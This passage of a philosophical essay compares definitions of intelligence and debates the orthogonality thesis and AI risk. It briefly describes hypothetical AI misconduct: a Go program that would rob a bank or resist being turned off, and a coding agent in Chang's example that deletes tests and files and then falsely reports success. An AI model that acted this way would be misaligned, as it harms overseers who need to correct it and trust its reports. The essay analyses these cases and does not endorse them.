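According to Chen, Wang defines intelligence as an information processor's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Intelligence in this sense means making the best use of what one has, and it doesn't guarantee success. In a survey that asked AI researchers and engineers about nine definitions, Wang's was the most popular, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. Under this definition, having an army would not make Stalin more intelligent. But the definition describes how well a system copes with shortage, so it is an awkward basis for defining superintelligence, because "super" suggests a system that lacks knowledge less often than we do.

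### Prediction, and benefiting from it

Chen compares six ways to define intelligence: by IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. He considers prediction the most promising because it explains how an agent achieves its goals. An agent that can't predict the results of its actions is effectively choosing at random.

Intelligence requires more than prediction. If two people both correctly predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, under a definition based on prediction they are equally intelligent. A weather-forecasting system would also be intelligent by that definition, although it never acts on its forecasts.

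The theory that brains work to minimise surprise has a related problem. An agent that cared only about this could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would ever surprise it. Staying there is close to the opposite of expanding one's options. Some researchers reply that evolution gave us reasons to leave, but Chen says that explanation is uncertain.

Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The predictions can be spontaneous or reactive. Spontaneous prediction means working out possible futures without an outside trigger, as when someone plans a trip. Reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, such as seeing a truck approach and knowing that it will hit you. He thinks that current AI systems mostly make reactive predictions,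 and that plants and fungi probably can't make spontaneous ones.

Under Chen's definition, a benefit counts toward intelligence only if it results from prediction. In the marshmallow experiment, children who waited received more marshmallows, but that result alone doesn't show whether a child foresaw the larger reward or waited for some other reason. The larger reward counts only for a child who foresaw it. A dictator's gains from luck or an inherited office don't count, and the definition excludes a virus that predicts nothing.

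But how much someone can "benefit" from a prediction depends partly on the power they already have. If two people predict that the price of wheat will double and invest everything they have, the one with $100 gains $100 and the one with $1 million gains $1 million. We can correct for this by comparing percentages, but a prisoner who makes the same prediction can't invest at all. The question-answering machine also makes excellent predictions and gains nothing from them. Chen's definition solves the problem in the umbrella example by including success, which is what caused the problem in the Stalin example.

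Richens and colleagues proved that a general agent must already contain a world model, so requiring prediction mainly excludes things like viruses and natural selection.

### Questioning one's goals

All these definitions measure an agent's intelligence by how it pursues a goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that human intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find good means to a given end.

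In one illustration, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to decide which problem the army should be solving and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon use the distinction to criticise a common argument about the dangers of AI. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They conclude that the first premise is about general intelligence and the second only about instrumental intelligence, so the argument doesn't work.

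Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I can win if I bribe my opponent, so I will rob a bank" and "I cannot win if someone turns me off". They don't expect it to think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary, because a program that can look far enough beyond the board to think of robbing a bank should also be able to question its goal.

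The proposed definition requires a system to expand its options, which usually means looking beyond its immediate task. A Go program that considers only legal moves will never acquire money or extra computers.

Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but denies that this would usually change them. Like the agent with the sliding-block puzzle, a machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, switching to preserving ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

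The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He does describe a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine accepts because this results in more paperclips. Häggström considers even this instrumental reasoning, and he can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

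He also answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but more intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then "killing everyone is bad" is also false when killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins.

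That answer depends on what "bad" means. The program might discover objective moral truths, but Häggström says that this would change its behaviour only if such truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. He is sceptical of them but doesn't rule them out, and he admits that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, he describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. Orthogonality implies that the path could end almost anywhere, while objective morality implies that it ends in one place. An intermediate possibility is that it has a moderate number of possible endings.

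Häggström's argument is stronger when the agent has a single, precise goal. Robbing a bank and questioning the value of Go both involve looking beyond the board, but the program's goal gives it a standard for judging only the robbery. People have many conflicting goals, so when we ask what we really want, we are often working out a ranking that we didn't have before. A machine with vague or conflicting goals would have a reason to do the same, so Müller and Cannon's point may apply to it even if there are no objective moral truths. The proposed definition assumes that this ranking is already settled.

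Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, agrees that questioning goals matters but calls it wisdom, and keeps "intelligence" for pursuing a goal. In one of Chang's examples, a coding agent told to clean up a collection of software deletes tests and inconvenient files, then reports success. Chang considers the agent intelligent enough to carry out the task but not wise enough to know what it should have left alone.

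Chang supports this division partly by appealing to the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the thesis is true, and that it would be false if intelligence brought wisdom with it. This wouldn't persuade Müller and Cannon, who accept the thesis only for instrumental intelligence. The example of the coding agent can also be read another way. Whoever gave the instruction wanted working software, so the agent may have misunderstood its goal, which would be a failure of intelligence on any definition.

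### Where agents come from

Definitions such as Legg and Hutter's start with an agent, an environment and a goal, and measure how well the agent achieves the goal. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) ask how an agent with a goal comes to exist. They argue that intelligence begins when a problem takes shape, before anyone solves it.

They doubt that a definition can become fully general by covering every goal. Whatever an agent does to achieve some goals will work against others, so a goal that included all of them would give it no direction. A particular goal gives an agent a point of view, which may develop gradually. For example, a baby learning to talk doesn't start with a clear idea of what it is trying to say. Two agents may also form their goals while interacting, so neither can treat the other as a fixed part of the environment.

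Weinbaum and Veitas call the process that produces agents, boundaries and goals "open-ended intelligence". The idea draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who tried to explain how subjects and objects arise without assuming that either already exists.

The critics have identified a real gap in the proposed definition. We can say that a process has expanded its options only if it is still the same process afterwards. Suppose the delivery robot and the lift's control system gradually start to work as one. The robot alone could reach five places, and the combined system can reach eight. We could say that the robot gained three places, or that a new agent formed that can reach eight. The same problem arises when two firms merge, or when a machine replaces most of its own code.

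Weinbaum and Veitas's account is very hard to test as a definition of intelligence. They accept that nobody can ever state their concept clearly, which is a serious weakness by Carnap's standard of exactness. The account may also cover too much. A new strain of virus also emerges from a process that had no plan for it, and the account would need a way to distinguish this from a child learning to think. It is more useful for explaining where intelligent agents come from than for recognising them.

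### Doing without a definition

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the book's website, argues that the concept is meaningful even though we can't define it precisely. Its evidence is that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains must explain this difference, whatever philosophers call it.

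The page compares intelligence to fire. People made fires long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. Likewise, people can build intelligent machines without defining intelligence, and those machines could be dangerous even if we don't agree that they are intelligent.

This is right about the danger, because a machine that took over the planet's resources would be just as harmful if it didn't meet somebody's definition. It is less helpful for deciding what counts as intelligence. Pointing at examples works well when everyone agrees about them, as with humans and chimpanzees, but people disagree about firms and about machines that only answer questions. The Nobel Prizes are also a less direct measure of brains than they seem. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but knew almost no chemistry, so the prizes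 also depend on writing, laboratories and generations of earlier work.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses "intelligence" as a label for the capabilities of predicting and steering the world, whatever process inside the machine produces them. It concedes that a machine with these capabilities might not be "truly intelligent" on some definitions, for instance because it reaches its conclusions very differently from a human. Another drawback, which the page doesn't discuss, is that the label doesn't separate an agent's intelligence from its power. A dictator is very capable of steering the world, but telling how much of that is due to his intelligence requires some account of what happens inside him or what he started with.
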